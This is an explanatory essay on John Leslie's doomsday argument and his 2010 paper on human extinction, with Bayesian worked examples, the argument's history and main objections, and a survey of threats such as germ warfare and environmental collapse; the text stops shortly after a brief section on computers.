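# John Leslie's "The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct" (2010)

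## The 2010 paper and the 1996 book behind it

The philosopher John Leslie published *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct* in *Philosophy* in 2010 (volume 85, number 4, pages 447–463). The paper discusses the chance that our species will die out before it spreads beyond Earth, and why that would matter. This summary is based on the paper's abstract.

Leslie begins by saying that a human race that survives a little longer will probably start to spread across its galaxy, though germ warfare, environmental collapse or "many another factor" might drive it to extinction first. He asks the reader to compare these two outcomes. If humans do spread across the galaxy, maybe only one in a hundred thousand of all the humans ever born will have lived as early as you. If they die out soon, your position was "fairly ordinary", because after the population explosion roughly ten per cent of all humans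 would have been your contemporaries. Leslie then appeals to the scientific principle that we should not treat what we observe as highly extraordinary when it could easily be fairly ordinary. The cosmologist Brandon Carter saw the consequence of this principle "to his dismay". Leslie grants that people disagree about how to apply it, but thinks it safe to conclude that humanity's chances of colonizing the galaxy cannot be high. He ends by urging us to make those chances as high as possible and to resist philosophers who argue that human extinction would be no tragedy.

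Leslie came to the subject of human extinction from the philosophy of religion. He taught at the University of Guelph, and in *Value and Existence* (1979) he defended the Platonic theory that the cosmos might exist because it is ethically needed. According to a short biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, *John Leslie, M.Litt. (Oxford), F.R.S.C*, this work led him to the "fine-tuning" of the universe, the apparent adjustment of its basic physical quantities to values that permit intelligent life. He became known for *Universes* (1989) and many articles on the question. One explanation of fine-tuning is that many universes exist and observers can find themselves only in the habitable ones. The same style of reasoning, applied to our place in human history, produces the doomsday argument.

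### The doomsday argument

The reasoning is easiest to follow with an example. A fair coin flip decides whether an urn holds 10 balls, numbered 1 to 10, or 100 balls, numbered 1 to 100. Each possibility has a prior probability of 1/2, which is the probability you give it before taking a piece of evidence into account. You then draw one ball at random, and it is number 3.

Both versions of the urn contain a ball 3, so the draw rules neither of them out. But a random draw produces ball 3 one time in 10 from the small urn and one time in 100 from the large one. Bayes's theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. You multiply the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then divide by the sum of those products. With the upright bar standing for "given":

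P(10 balls | ball 3) = (1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 0.05 ÷ 0.055 = 10/11

The result, about 91 per cent, is the posterior probability. Counting gives the same answer. In 200 rounds, each urn should come up about 100 times. Ball 3 should appear about ten times from the small urn and about once from the large one. So of the eleven rounds in which you see ball 3, ten involve the small urn.

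Drawing ball 7 would have had exactly the same effect as drawing ball 3, because each urn contains one of each. Drawing ball 61 would have proved that the urn was large. The prior also matters a good deal. Someone who began only 5 per cent confident in the small urn would end at about 34 per cent after drawing ball 3.

The philosopher Mark Greenberg used this urn example, including ball 3, to explain Leslie's reasoning in *Apocalypse not just now*, a review for the London Review of Books. In *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, Nick Bostrom reaches the same result with people in place of balls. He imagines a hundred numbered cubicles and a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, one person is created in every cubicle; if it lands tails, one person is created in each of cubicles 1 to 10 only. You find yourself in a cubicle, open the door and see the number 7 on the outside. You should now be about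 91 per cent confident that the coin landed tails.

That story needs an extra premise because you weren't drawn at random from an urn. Bostrom calls this premise the self-sampling assumption. It is the principle that you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of all actual observers. He supports it with a bet. Suppose that 90 of 100 occupied cubicles are blue on the outside and 10 are red, and that each occupant has to guess the colour of their own. If everyone guesses blue, 90 people win, compared with about 50 if everyone tosses a coin.

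The last step is from cubicles to history. A person's birth rank is their position in the sequence of all human births, past and future, and for people alive now Bostrom puts it at about 60 billion. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he compares two possible totals for all the humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose that the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and the rest gives the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent. A random human has one chance in 200 billion of holding your exact rank if the smaller total is right, and one in 200 trillion if the larger one is. The first chance is a thousand times the second, so:

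P(200 billion | your rank) = (0.05 × 1000) ÷ (0.05 × 1000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.98

The risk has risen from 5 per cent to 98 per cent, and the only new evidence is your place in the order of human births. Greenberg puts that place at about 50 billion and other writers at about 100 billion, but the result is the same as long as both possible population totals exceed the figure used. The size of the shift depends on the ratio between the totals, which is why the argument makes a galactic future, with its enormous population, so improbable. Critics reply, among other things, that nobody is entitled to treat themselves as a random draw from the whole of human history.

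Leslie seldom wrote the argument out as a calculation, preferring analogies and bets. In a 1990 article that Bostrom quotes, he reasons that a long galactic future would put him among the first 0.00001 per cent of humans, while early extinction would make him fairly typical. He concludes, "let me therefore assume that the human race will rapidly die out". Taken alone, that line overstates his position. As Bostrom notes, Leslie insists that the argument only shifts probabilities, so someone who starts out extremely confident of a long human future may remain fairly confident afterwards. Precautions still help, because reducing the real dangers lowers the prior probability of early extinction, and the posterior falls with it.

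### Who found it

Carter had introduced the term "anthropic principle" in the early 1970s for a rule about allowing for the bias in an observer's own situation. In a 2004 lecture, *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, he explained it as a compromise between assuming that we are at the centre of things and assuming that our neighbourhood is a fair sample of all space and time. Under this rule, we should spread prior probability evenly over all observers comparable with ourselves. We can then accept that our surroundings are unusual, since most of the universe is uninhabitable, but we should not suppose that our position is also unusual among observers. The doomsday argument relies on this second use of the rule.

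By Leslie's account, Carter saw that consequence in the early 1980s and spoke about it but did not publish it. Leslie heard of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and was, in his own words, working "only from rumours about how Carter was running it". He published his first version in May 1989 in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*. Ćirković's 2002 guide to the literature, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, lists that version as the first to appear in print anywhere.

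The rumours may have been a simplified version of Carter's argument. McCutcheon (2018), in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, reconstructs the argument from Carter's published work on other problems and finds the urn version too crude. With even prior odds on Bostrom's two totals, the urn reasoning gives early extinction a probability of 99.9 per cent. McCutcheon's reconstruction allows for uncertainty about how often species like ours die early, and gives a probability of about 66 to 97 per cent, depending on how one distributes that uncertainty. Carter himself, in the 2004 lecture, credited the thesis "particularly" to Leslie and called its conclusion rather obvious, though he added that a gradual fall in population would satisfy it as well as a catastrophe would.

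The astrophysicist Richard Gott independently found a version of the argument and published it in *Nature* in 1993. He reasoned that if you come upon something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of that life, in which case its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. He had applied this to the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. Applied to 60 billion past births, the method gives between about 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion births to come. Bostrom objects that Gott ignores whatever else we know. For example, a man with explosives in his truck and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from its age. In Leslie's version, such knowledge can be included in the prior. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) report in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* that Gott later explained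 that he had been assuming one particular, deliberately vague prior.

Kopf and colleagues also credit the physicist Holger Nielsen with an independent discovery. Bostrom dates Nielsen's version to 1981 but suspects that Tipler may have influenced it, so its independence is less certain than Gott's.

Carter kept fairly quiet, so Leslie took on the defence of the argument. Kopf and colleagues cited sixteen of his writings in 1994. Greenberg, who thinks the argument fails, calls Leslie its "foremost proponent" and concedes that he responded ingeniously to many objections.

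### *The End of the World*

Leslie gathered this work into a book, *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (Routledge, 1996). The first two chapters, "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers", survey the threats, from nuclear war to hostile extraterrestrials. The third, "Judging the Risks", assesses how likely they are. Leslie asks "Why Prolong Human History?" in the fourth, then gives two full chapters to the doomsday argument, one to set it out and one to test it.

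Leslie devotes the seventh and last chapter to the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Arms races are a standard example. Nuclear revenge raises the related question of whether there could be any reason to strike back once deterrence has failed.

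Leslie introduces the argument on the book's first page, well before the chapters devoted to it. Lampton (2019), a Berkeley physicist, quotes the passage in the critique *Doomsday*: "We ought to have some reluctance to believe that we are very exceptionally early". Leslie's example there is the earliest 0.001 per cent of all humans, the same fraction as the one in a hundred thousand in the 2010 abstract. By page 23 he is answering objections. Each of the 2010 paper's main claims has a counterpart in the book, with the threats in chapters 1 and 2, the defence of a human future in chapter 4, and the reasoning from birth rank in chapters 5 and 6.

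### How likely Leslie thought extinction was in 1996

Leslie calls early human extinction "Doom Soon", and in 1996 he used the term for extinction within 500 years. His newspaper essay *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996), published on 16 February, a month before the book was due, describes how his own estimate of that risk changed. Considering only the dangers, he had been inclined to put it at about 5 per cent, which he called a "guesstimate". He raised it to 40 per cent after taking the doomsday argument into account.

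The book is slightly more optimistic. In his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), the engineer Ronald Bracewell quotes Leslie as calling the chance of surviving the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That leaves a risk of about 30 per cent, possibly more, since 70 per cent is the top of Leslie's estimate. The ten-point gap between the book and the paper means little because both figures are rough judgements.

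The evidence has to multiply the odds of extinction by about 13 to raise its probability from 5 to 40 per cent, and by about 8 to raise it to 30 per cent. Bostrom's example also starts at 5 per cent, but it multiplies the odds by a thousand and ends at 98 per cent. Leslie's figures are much lower because he thought the world was probably indeterministic, which weakens the argument, as he acknowledged in *Risking human extinction* (1999).

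Bracewell complained instead that, after chapters of detailed risk assessment, Leslie declines to combine the separate dangers into a total and reports only what he "feels inclined to say". Actuaries routinely combine independent risks by multiplying the chances of surviving each, so ten dangers of 3 per cent apiece leave a 74 per cent chance of escaping them all. Bracewell is right that Leslie could have done this. It would have shown readers which dangers contributed most to the total, but it would not have made the total much more trustworthy, since each figure used would still have been a guess.

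Leslie later defined Doom Soon by an event instead of a span of years. In his October 2002 newspaper essay *'Doom soon' scenarios*, "soon" means while the colonization of the galaxy has scarcely begun. He added that this could well mean within the next few centuries. Judging by the dangers alone, he gave humanity about an 80 per cent chance of lasting millions of years more. He then asked whether that estimate could be right, given that surviving so long would place him and his readers among the earliest millionth of all humans.

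## The argument from galactic colonization

Leslie did not give a number in answer to that question, but his 2010 figures and the 80 per cent from 2002 are enough to calculate one.

Leslie's 10 per cent, for early extinction, covers only the people alive at the same time as you, while his one in 100,000, for a galactic future, covers everybody born up to now, including the dead. Because the figures measure different things, dividing the first by the second does not show that early extinction makes your position 10,000 times more probable.

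A fair comparison counts everyone born so far in both cases. If extinction comes almost at once, almost everyone who will ever live has already been born, so the chance that a random human lived as early as you is close to 1. If humans fill the galaxy, the chance is one in 100,000. Early extinction therefore makes your position about 100,000 times more probable. Counting only your contemporaries gives the same ratio, since they make up one in ten of all humans in the first case and one in a million in the second. If 60 billion people have been born so far, these odds imply a galactic total of 6 quadrillion.

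### A worked example

Leslie did not publish the following calculation, which is a reconstruction. It takes as its prior the 80 per cent chance that Leslie gave in 2002 to humans surviving for millions of years, and it counts such survival as colonization. Leslie came close to doing the same, since he thought that a species that lived so long would presumably spread through its whole galaxy, perhaps in as little as 600,000 years. The calculation assigns the other 20 per cent to extinction before colonization begins.

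P(colonization | your rank) = (0.8 × 1/100,000) ÷ (0.8 × 1/100,000 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.00004

The probability of colonization has fallen from 80 per cent to about 0.004 per cent, or one chance in 25,000. To end up at even odds, you would have to start out 99.999 per cent sure of colonization. Changing the details makes little difference. If extinction comes only after 200 billion people have been born, the result is about 0.013 per cent. If we are among the earliest millionth of humans, the fraction Leslie used in 2002, it is 0.0004 per cent.

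A contributor to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) reasoned that if we are typical observers, very few civilizations can survive long enough to become large. In the contributor's example, the probability of surviving that long "cannot be much more than one in 10 million". Leslie's 2010 conclusion that humanity's chances of colonizing the galaxy "cannot be high" is far milder. Someone who put those chances at 30 per cent could agree with it.

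### Why Leslie stopped at "cannot be high"

In other papers, Leslie gives indeterminism as a reason for caution. If the present state of the world does not settle its future, there may not yet be any fact about how many humans will ever live.

In a variation on the urn example, an urn contains 10 balls and you draw number 3. Someone then tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, adds another 90 balls. Your draw gives you no reason to think the coin will land tails, because you could not have drawn any of the extra balls. If human survival depends on chance events that have yet to happen, our birth ranks may be more like this draw than the original one.

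In *Testing the Doomsday Argument* (1994), Leslie conceded that radical indeterminism weakens the argument, but he thought it still had some force, perhaps showing only that we should not be highly confident of a long future. High confidence would amount to saying that indeterminism is unlikely to be relevant.

He makes this point very briefly. If you are 99 per cent sure that humans will colonize the galaxy, you think that hardly any of the chance events ahead could stop them. The total number of humans is then nearly settled too, so your birth rank counts against a huge total at almost full strength, which should lower your confidence. Someone who gives colonization a 50 per cent chance, because they think it depends on events that could go either way, can keep much closer to their original estimate. Leslie (1997) drew the same conclusion in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*,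 writing that even in an indeterministic world the argument cautions us against believing that a long future "is as good as determined".

On this reading, the argument sets an upper limit on reasonable confidence, which would explain the 2010 paper's wording. But Leslie's reasoning doesn't determine where that limit lies, and 80 per cent is hard to place because it is high but still leaves a good deal to chance.

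Leslie would have put the risk above 30 per cent if he had not thought that the universe might well be significantly indeterministic, according to a private communication from him reported in *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (Smith 1998), a critical notice of the book. If the argument multiplied the odds of extinction by the same factor of about eight in the galactic case, the probability of colonization would fall from 80 per cent to about 33 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the 1996 estimate concerned a different event. Still, 33 per cent fits much better than 0.004 per cent with Leslie's 2002 verdict that early extinction "quite probably" awaits us.

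Leslie kept to this moderate position in later papers. In 1999 he wrote that people who accept even the weakened argument will be more reluctant to believe that humans will survive for very long, but that we may well have a good chance of lasting another five centuries. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he used indeterminism for a different purpose, to defend the possibility of an endless afterlife. Reasoning like Carter's seems to count against such an afterlife, since anyone now alive would be extraordinarily early in an endless series of experiences. Leslie replied that such reasoning may break down for infinite series, and that in a non-deterministic world it may not support "a strongly pessimistic conclusion". Two years later, in the same journal, he thought it safe to say that the chances of colonization cannot be high. The two statements are compatible,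 because a chance can be less than high without being tiny.

Leslie claims that indeterminism weakens the argument. *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (Franceschi, 2002) offers an apparent counterexample, a device that releases numbered balls in order and stops at random. A coin toss at some point before the tenth ball determines whether the device holds 10 balls or 1,000. Franceschi argues that the number on the last ball released still favours the smaller total. However, this holds only for balls released after the toss. If the toss is due at ball 6 and the device stops at ball 3, you have learned nothing about the coin, because up to that point the device works the same way whichever side will land up. We are in a similar position if the events that will decide colonization still lie ahead. Franceschi acknowledges that his device doesn't cover every kind of indeterminism, and it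 doesn't seem to cover this one.

The physicist Ken Olum raises a different difficulty. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so nothing is left to chance. But then the long-lived and short-lived human races both exist, and defenders of the doomsday argument agree that it no longer applies. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) finds it strange that our risk of disaster should depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics. This is a real problem for Leslie's position, because the two interpretations he would have to distinguish can imply the same physical dangers.

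### From five centuries to the galaxy

The subject of Leslie's conclusions also changed. In 1996 he wrote about extinction within five centuries, in 2002 about extinction before colonization had properly begun, and in 2010 about the odds of colonization itself.

The later conclusions fit the argument better, because birth rank is evidence about numbers of people rather than dates. At about 130 million births a year, another 500 years would add about 65 billion people and roughly double the total so far. Your birth rank is then only about twice as probable if humanity ends tomorrow as if it ends in five centuries, a small difference by the standards of this argument. The difference becomes large only if the people who survive the next five centuries have an enormous number of descendants. Leslie needed that assumption in 1996, and by 2010 his conclusion itself referred to those descendants.

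The drawback is that the conclusion no longer includes a date. If humans died out in the year 5000 without leaving Earth, the statements of 2002 and 2010 would both be correct, although humanity would have outlived the five centuries that worried Leslie in 1996. The 2010 statement doesn't require extinction, since a small population could stay on Earth for a very long time. The argument against galactic colonization would also apply to a large population that lasted that long. Leslie pointed out in *Testing the Doomsday Argument* that long survival even at the present population could put us in the earliest 0.01 per cent of humans.

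### Are we a random sample?

The ratio of 100,000 to 1 depends on treating yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Mark Greenberg rejects this assumption in his review for the London Review of Books. He argues that drawing ball 3 favours the small urn only if every ball is equally likely to be drawn and ball 3 was certain to be in the small urn. If balls 11 to 100 were so heavy that they sank out of reach, you would be as likely to draw ball 3 from the large urn as from the small one. If the small urn could contain any 10 of the 100 balls, no draw would favour it.

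Greenberg thinks humans don't satisfy these conditions, because nobody selected you by a method that gave every past, present and future human an equal chance. He also thinks Leslie's talk of "ordinary" and "exceptional" positions hides the problem. Suppose an urn contains either 20 names or 40, and yours is the 20th drawn. This makes the smaller number more likely, even though 20th is in the middle of 40. The inference depends on how probable your position is on each hypothesis, and these probabilities can differ even when the position is ordinary on both. This is a fair criticism of the wording of the 2010 abstract, which contrasts the "fairly ordinary" with the "highly extraordinary", but it doesn't affect the calculation above, which compares probabilities directly.

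Bostrom (2001), in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, replies that the self-sampling assumption is only a rule for setting degrees of belief, not a claim about how anyone came to be born. He imagines that amnesia has made you forget your birth rank, and that someone reliable tells you there will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans in total. Learning that your rank was above 200 billion would rule out the smaller total, so learning that it is 60 billion must make the smaller total more likely. You now have the same information as somebody who never forgot, and should reach the same conclusion.

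This answers the complaint that no lottery took place. It also deals with Greenberg's point that "soon" and "later" are always measured from the time when someone runs the argument, because Bostrom's totals are fixed numbers. But Bostrom admits in *The Doomsday Argument* that the appeal to ignorance has an unresolved problem. You would need to forget your place in history while remembering all your evidence about war, disease and the other dangers, and it is unclear whether anybody can describe such a state. The amnesia story also takes for granted what you should believe before you learn your rank, which the self-indication assumption challenges.

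### Who counts as human?

A random member must be drawn from some group, called the reference class. *The Doomsday Argument* quotes Leslie's 1996 view that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it". He reasoned that, barring disaster, the next few centuries would contain plenty of people whom everyone would recognize as human. That was a sensible defence of a claim about five centuries, although Bostrom thought Leslie underestimated how soon machines might think as well as we do.

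Leslie lets you include or exclude descendants with "three arms or with godlike intelligence", depending on what you want to know. This is a much weaker defence of a claim about the galaxy, because galactic colonists are exactly the descendants whose humanity is in doubt. If you exclude them, the argument supports only the prediction that there won't be many more people like us, which could come true in a galaxy full of our descendants.

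The choice of reference class cannot be completely free either. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, points out that you are not a random member of the class of humans and oak trees, since you could not have been an oak. The class of people born in the same week as you or later is too narrow. You would be exceptionally early in it, and might conclude that the human race was going to end in the week of your birth. Leslie, following Carter's suggestion, replied that the prior probability of this was so tiny that no absurd conclusion would follow. Bostrom seems right to answer that a single prior cannot correct for every badly chosen class, because the size of the probability shift depends on the class while the evidence about the dangers does not.

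### Does your existence favour a larger future?

Greenberg's condition that ball 3 must be certain to be in the small urn leads to a more serious objection. Suppose you are a random member of the 6 quadrillion humans of the galactic future. If humanity died out now, 99,999 in every 100,000 of those people would never exist, and you would probably be one of them. Your existence therefore seems to favour colonization. The self-indication assumption generalizes this by holding that your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers who would exist if they were true.

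In the worked example, the rule restores the 80 per cent exactly. The prior odds of colonization are 4 to 1. Your existence multiplies them by 100,000, because there are 100,000 times as many people in the galactic future. Your birth rank then divides them by 100,000, which brings them back to 4 to 1. These factors cancel whatever the two totals are, because the calculation multiplies by their ratio once and divides by it once. According to *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, another chapter of Bostrom's book, Dennis Dieks first raised something like this objection in 1992, and Kopf, Krtouš and Page first showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact.

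Olum gives the fullest early defence of the rule. He imagines an experimenter who tosses a fair coin and then picks people at random from a large pool of volunteers. If the coin lands heads, she picks ten people and puts them in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, she picks a thousand and puts them in rooms 1 to 1,000. If you find that she has picked you, tails is 100 times more likely than heads. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the odds return to even. Olum says the doomsday argument would be right only if the experimenter had guaranteed you a place however the coin landed. But she couldn't guarantee that to all of the thousand people she might pick, because only ten people get rooms if the coin lands heads.

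Olum also gives an example close to Leslie's subject, in which a gambler is about to throw fair dice and plans to spend any winnings on space colonies, which would greatly increase the number of people who ever live. Followed strictly, the doomsday argument implies that she should expect to lose more often than she would from the odds of the dice alone, which is very hard to believe.

Leslie rejected the self-indication assumption. Bostrom reports his view in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, using a case in which God tosses a coin once to decide whether to create ten people or one. Leslie held that finding yourself alive is no evidence of how the coin landed, because merely possible people never find themselves in any situation.

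Bostrom's best-known reply to the self-indication assumption is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physical evidence favours neither, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. The assumption implies that the philosopher is right, because it favours the theory with more observers. Birth rank cannot cancel this effect, because we don't know our position among all the observers in the universe. Bostrom adds that the assumption would make us certain that the universe is infinite, provided we gave that any chance to begin with.

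Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning but questions its starting point. He suggests that perhaps we should consider a theory less likely in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. That would remove the absurdity, but the proposal seems to have little else in its favour.

McCutcheon describes a middle position in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*. He separates chance events from the theories that give their probabilities. If you knew that 80 per cent of species like ours colonize their galaxies, your birth rank would give you no reason to change that figure for humanity. But nobody knows the true rate, so your early rank favours theories on which most such species die young. The number of observers alone doesn't favour one theory over another, so this reasoning doesn't support the presumptuous philosopher. Joshua Knobe, Olum and Alexander Vilenkin reached a related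 conclusion in a 2006 paper listed in Bostrom's *Preprint archive*. They found that in an infinite universe with infinitely many civilizations, the doomsday argument applies only to dangers that shorten the average life of all civilizations, not to those that affect ours alone.

Mogensen continues the dispute in *Doomsday rings twice*, starting from the claim that we live in an unusually dangerous and decisive period rather than from birth rank. If humans go on to have a vast future, we would be among the most important people who ever lived. He considers whether the improbability of that should also lower our confidence in such a future.

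Matthew Adelstein argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*, 2024) that anyone who rejects the assumption has to accept the doomsday argument and even stranger results. In one of his examples, a nuclear device will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If humanity would otherwise have a very long future, the doomsday reasoner should expect a 47. Adelstein considers this absurd, and finds the presumptuous philosopher much less troubling. Given his view of indeterminism, Leslie could reply that the result of a truly random generator is not yet settled, so birth rank is poor evidence about it. But the same reply applies to every chance event on which colonization depends, so the more such events there are, the less reason the doomsday argument gives Leslie to lower his original 80 per cent.

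## Germ warfare, environmental collapse and the other threats

That 80 per cent, like Leslie's 1996 starting figure of a 5 per cent risk within 500 years, depends on what could kill everybody. In his review of *The End of the World* for Times Higher Education, Ronald Bracewell listed 23 dangers that the book covers, in three groups, plus a fourth group of harmful ideas.

| Group | Dangers |
|---|---|
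| Recognized risks | Nuclear, biological and chemical warfare; loss of the ozone layer; greenhouse warming; poisoning by pollution; disease |
| Neglected natural risks | Volcanic eruptions; asteroids and comets; an extreme ice age as the solar system crosses an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge astronomical explosions; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; something unknown |
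| Neglected man-made risks | Unwillingness to have children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; the failure of another technology on which survival had come to depend; a new big bang in a laboratory; an all-destroying phase transition; hostile extraterrestrials; something unknown |
| Risks from philosophy | Threats associated with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism, which puts the reduction of suffering first; the prisoner's dilemma |

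Natural dangers add very little to Leslie's 5 per cent, so nearly all of it has to come from human activity. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, reports an estimate based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*. It puts the chance of natural hazards wiping us out in any given year at less than one in 870,000, or less than 0.06 per cent over Leslie's five centuries. Modern civilization may be more fragile than early human societies were, but even a risk ten times as large would make up only about a ninth of the 5 per cent.

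### Germ warfare

Leslie wrote in his February 1996 essay that genetic engineering had made biological warfare very threatening. Attackers could create essentially new diseases and spread them through the air. A country that started such a war could vaccinate its own people first, but the vaccines might fail.

By October 2002, Leslie considered germ warfare the most likely cause of early extinction. Very small equipment could now produce quantities of virus that had once required large factories, so germs might become "the poor man's atomic bomb". He also thought genetic engineering had made it easy to design completely lethal organisms.

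Aggressors might release a germ that could kill them too, trusting a vaccine that then failed. A country losing a war might be desperate enough to risk killing everyone. Terrorists might threaten to end the human race and carry out the threat when a government refused their demands. In the abstract of the 2010 paper, Leslie lists germ warfare first among the dangers, though the order may mean nothing.

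This account is weakest where it moves from a terrible epidemic to the death of everybody. Leslie cited experiments dating from 1948 as evidence that a few aircraft could infect almost everyone in Britain, but that would leave most of the world untouched. In 1996 he had mentioned myxomatosis, which killed 99.8% of infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. If a disease that deadly had infected all 5.7 billion people alive in 1996, about 11 million would have survived, easily enough to continue the species if they could feed themselves.

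Leslie seems to have had a deadlier germ in mind. He wrote in 2002 that Australian researchers had recently created a modified mousepox by mistake, and that it killed every infected mouse "without exception". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, all ten mice in the experimental sample died, which was unexpected, but the death rate among mice already vaccinated against mousepox was a little over 60 per cent. Leslie's "without exception" is therefore true only of the unvaccinated mice. Their sample was also small, since a virus that kills 90 per cent of mice would still kill all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

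The vaccinated mice are better evidence for Leslie's case than the ten he mentioned. He had been warning since 1996 that an aggressor's vaccines might fail, and vaccination failed to save most of these animals. But the researchers inoculated the mice with the virus, so the deaths are evidence of how lethal it was, not of how well it would spread. A germ that threatened the whole human race would need to be both extremely lethal and extremely contagious.

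ÓhÉigeartaigh sets the same two conditions for any disease to cause extinction, and knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could meet them. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. In the closest human precedent, epidemics brought by European colonists killed an estimated 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas, but some people survived.

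Engineered diseases are harder to assess because they need not resemble past ones. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged in 2017 that the chance of a biological weapon causing extinction was extremely low, though they did not rule it out. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over the next century. David Thorstad, another philosopher, has criticized that figure as too high.

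Later work supports Leslie's point about who might use such weapons. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that progress in biology is reducing the money and expertise needed to make dangerous organisms, which could put them within reach of small groups. Some groups have had nearly apocalyptic aims, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks and tried to make a weapon from anthrax. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They thought such bacteria would probably get past the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Mirror bacteria could therefore threaten survivors' food as well as the survivors themselves, which makes them a better example of a possible extinction threat than mousepox.

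### Environmental collapse

In 1996, Leslie described environmental collapse as a combination of greenhouse warming, ozone loss, thousands of industrial poisons, habitat destruction, and modern farming's dependence on a few species. According to Bracewell, Leslie argued that some effects of pollution are global, in response to the objection that people in remote places would survive.

Leslie also worried about population growth, and wrote that the population was doubling in as little as 35 years. Growth was slower than that even then, since doubling takes about 50 years at 1.4 per cent a year, the rate Bracewell gave a few months later. Researchers increasingly expect the population to peak and begin to fall within this century.

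In both newspaper essays, Leslie's greatest environmental fear was of warming that causes more warming. Rising temperatures could release methane from the tundra and from sediments under the sea. Methane is a greenhouse gas, about 30 times as strong as carbon dioxide molecule for molecule by Leslie's figure, so its release would raise temperatures further. In 2002, Leslie added that heat could kill vegetation, and that the bare land would then grow hotter and kill still more. He also feared that water vapour, which tends to form clouds that reflect more heat than they trap, might eventually become a disastrous greenhouse gas. Water vapour is already an important greenhouse gas, so the question is how much its effect will grow. For the worst case, he quoted the scientist James Lovelock, who wrote that the Earth could heat up almost to the boiling point of water.

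Feedback of this kind does not have to run out of control. If each degree of warming causes another half a degree, an initial degree causes 0.5 more, which causes 0.25 more, and so on, and the total approaches 2 degrees. If f is the extra warming that each degree causes, the total is 1/(1 − f) degrees for each initial degree. The total is 10 degrees at f = 0.9, and it has no limit only when f reaches 1. Leslie's examples are good reasons to think that f is greater than zero, but they do not show that it is anywhere near 1, as his worst case requires.

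Leslie blamed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, for neglecting such possibilities. He argued that it had left out the worst cases to reach the consensus it needed to influence politicians. Later work supports this complaint. A group led by Luke Kemp argued in 2022 that the worst outcomes of climate change, including extinction, remain "dangerously unexplored". Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he had expected to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect like the one on Venus, but found that scientists had not conclusively settled the question. He added that even the IPCC's standard models do not exclude warming of well over 6 degrees, perhaps as much as 10.

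The evidence that climate change could cause human extinction is much weaker. The IPCC's sixth assessment estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5 to 4 degrees of warming, a narrower range than before, which makes the extreme cases less probable. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low. Uncertainties remain about clouds and about methane from thawing ground. In one model, low cloud breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, several times the present level, adding another 8 degrees. That would be a catastrophe, but people live in a great range of climates, and nobody has shown that it would make all of them uninhabitable.

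Environmental collapse may be more dangerous as a cause of other disasters than in itself. Leslie said in 2002 that it could increase the temptation to go to war. He thought the countries with the worst environmental damage had until then been too poor to fight, but that cheap biological weapons would remove that obstacle. On this view, environmental collapse and germ warfare, the two threats he named in 2010, could easily be stages of a single disaster.

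### Computers and artificial intelligence

Computers have one entry in the 1996 catalogue and one paragraph in that year's essay, where Leslie wrote that they "pose the main threat in the near future". He was comparing them with nanotechnology's tiny self-copying machines, which he didn't expect to be dangerous for two or three centuries, so the remark doesn't rank computers above germs or bombs.

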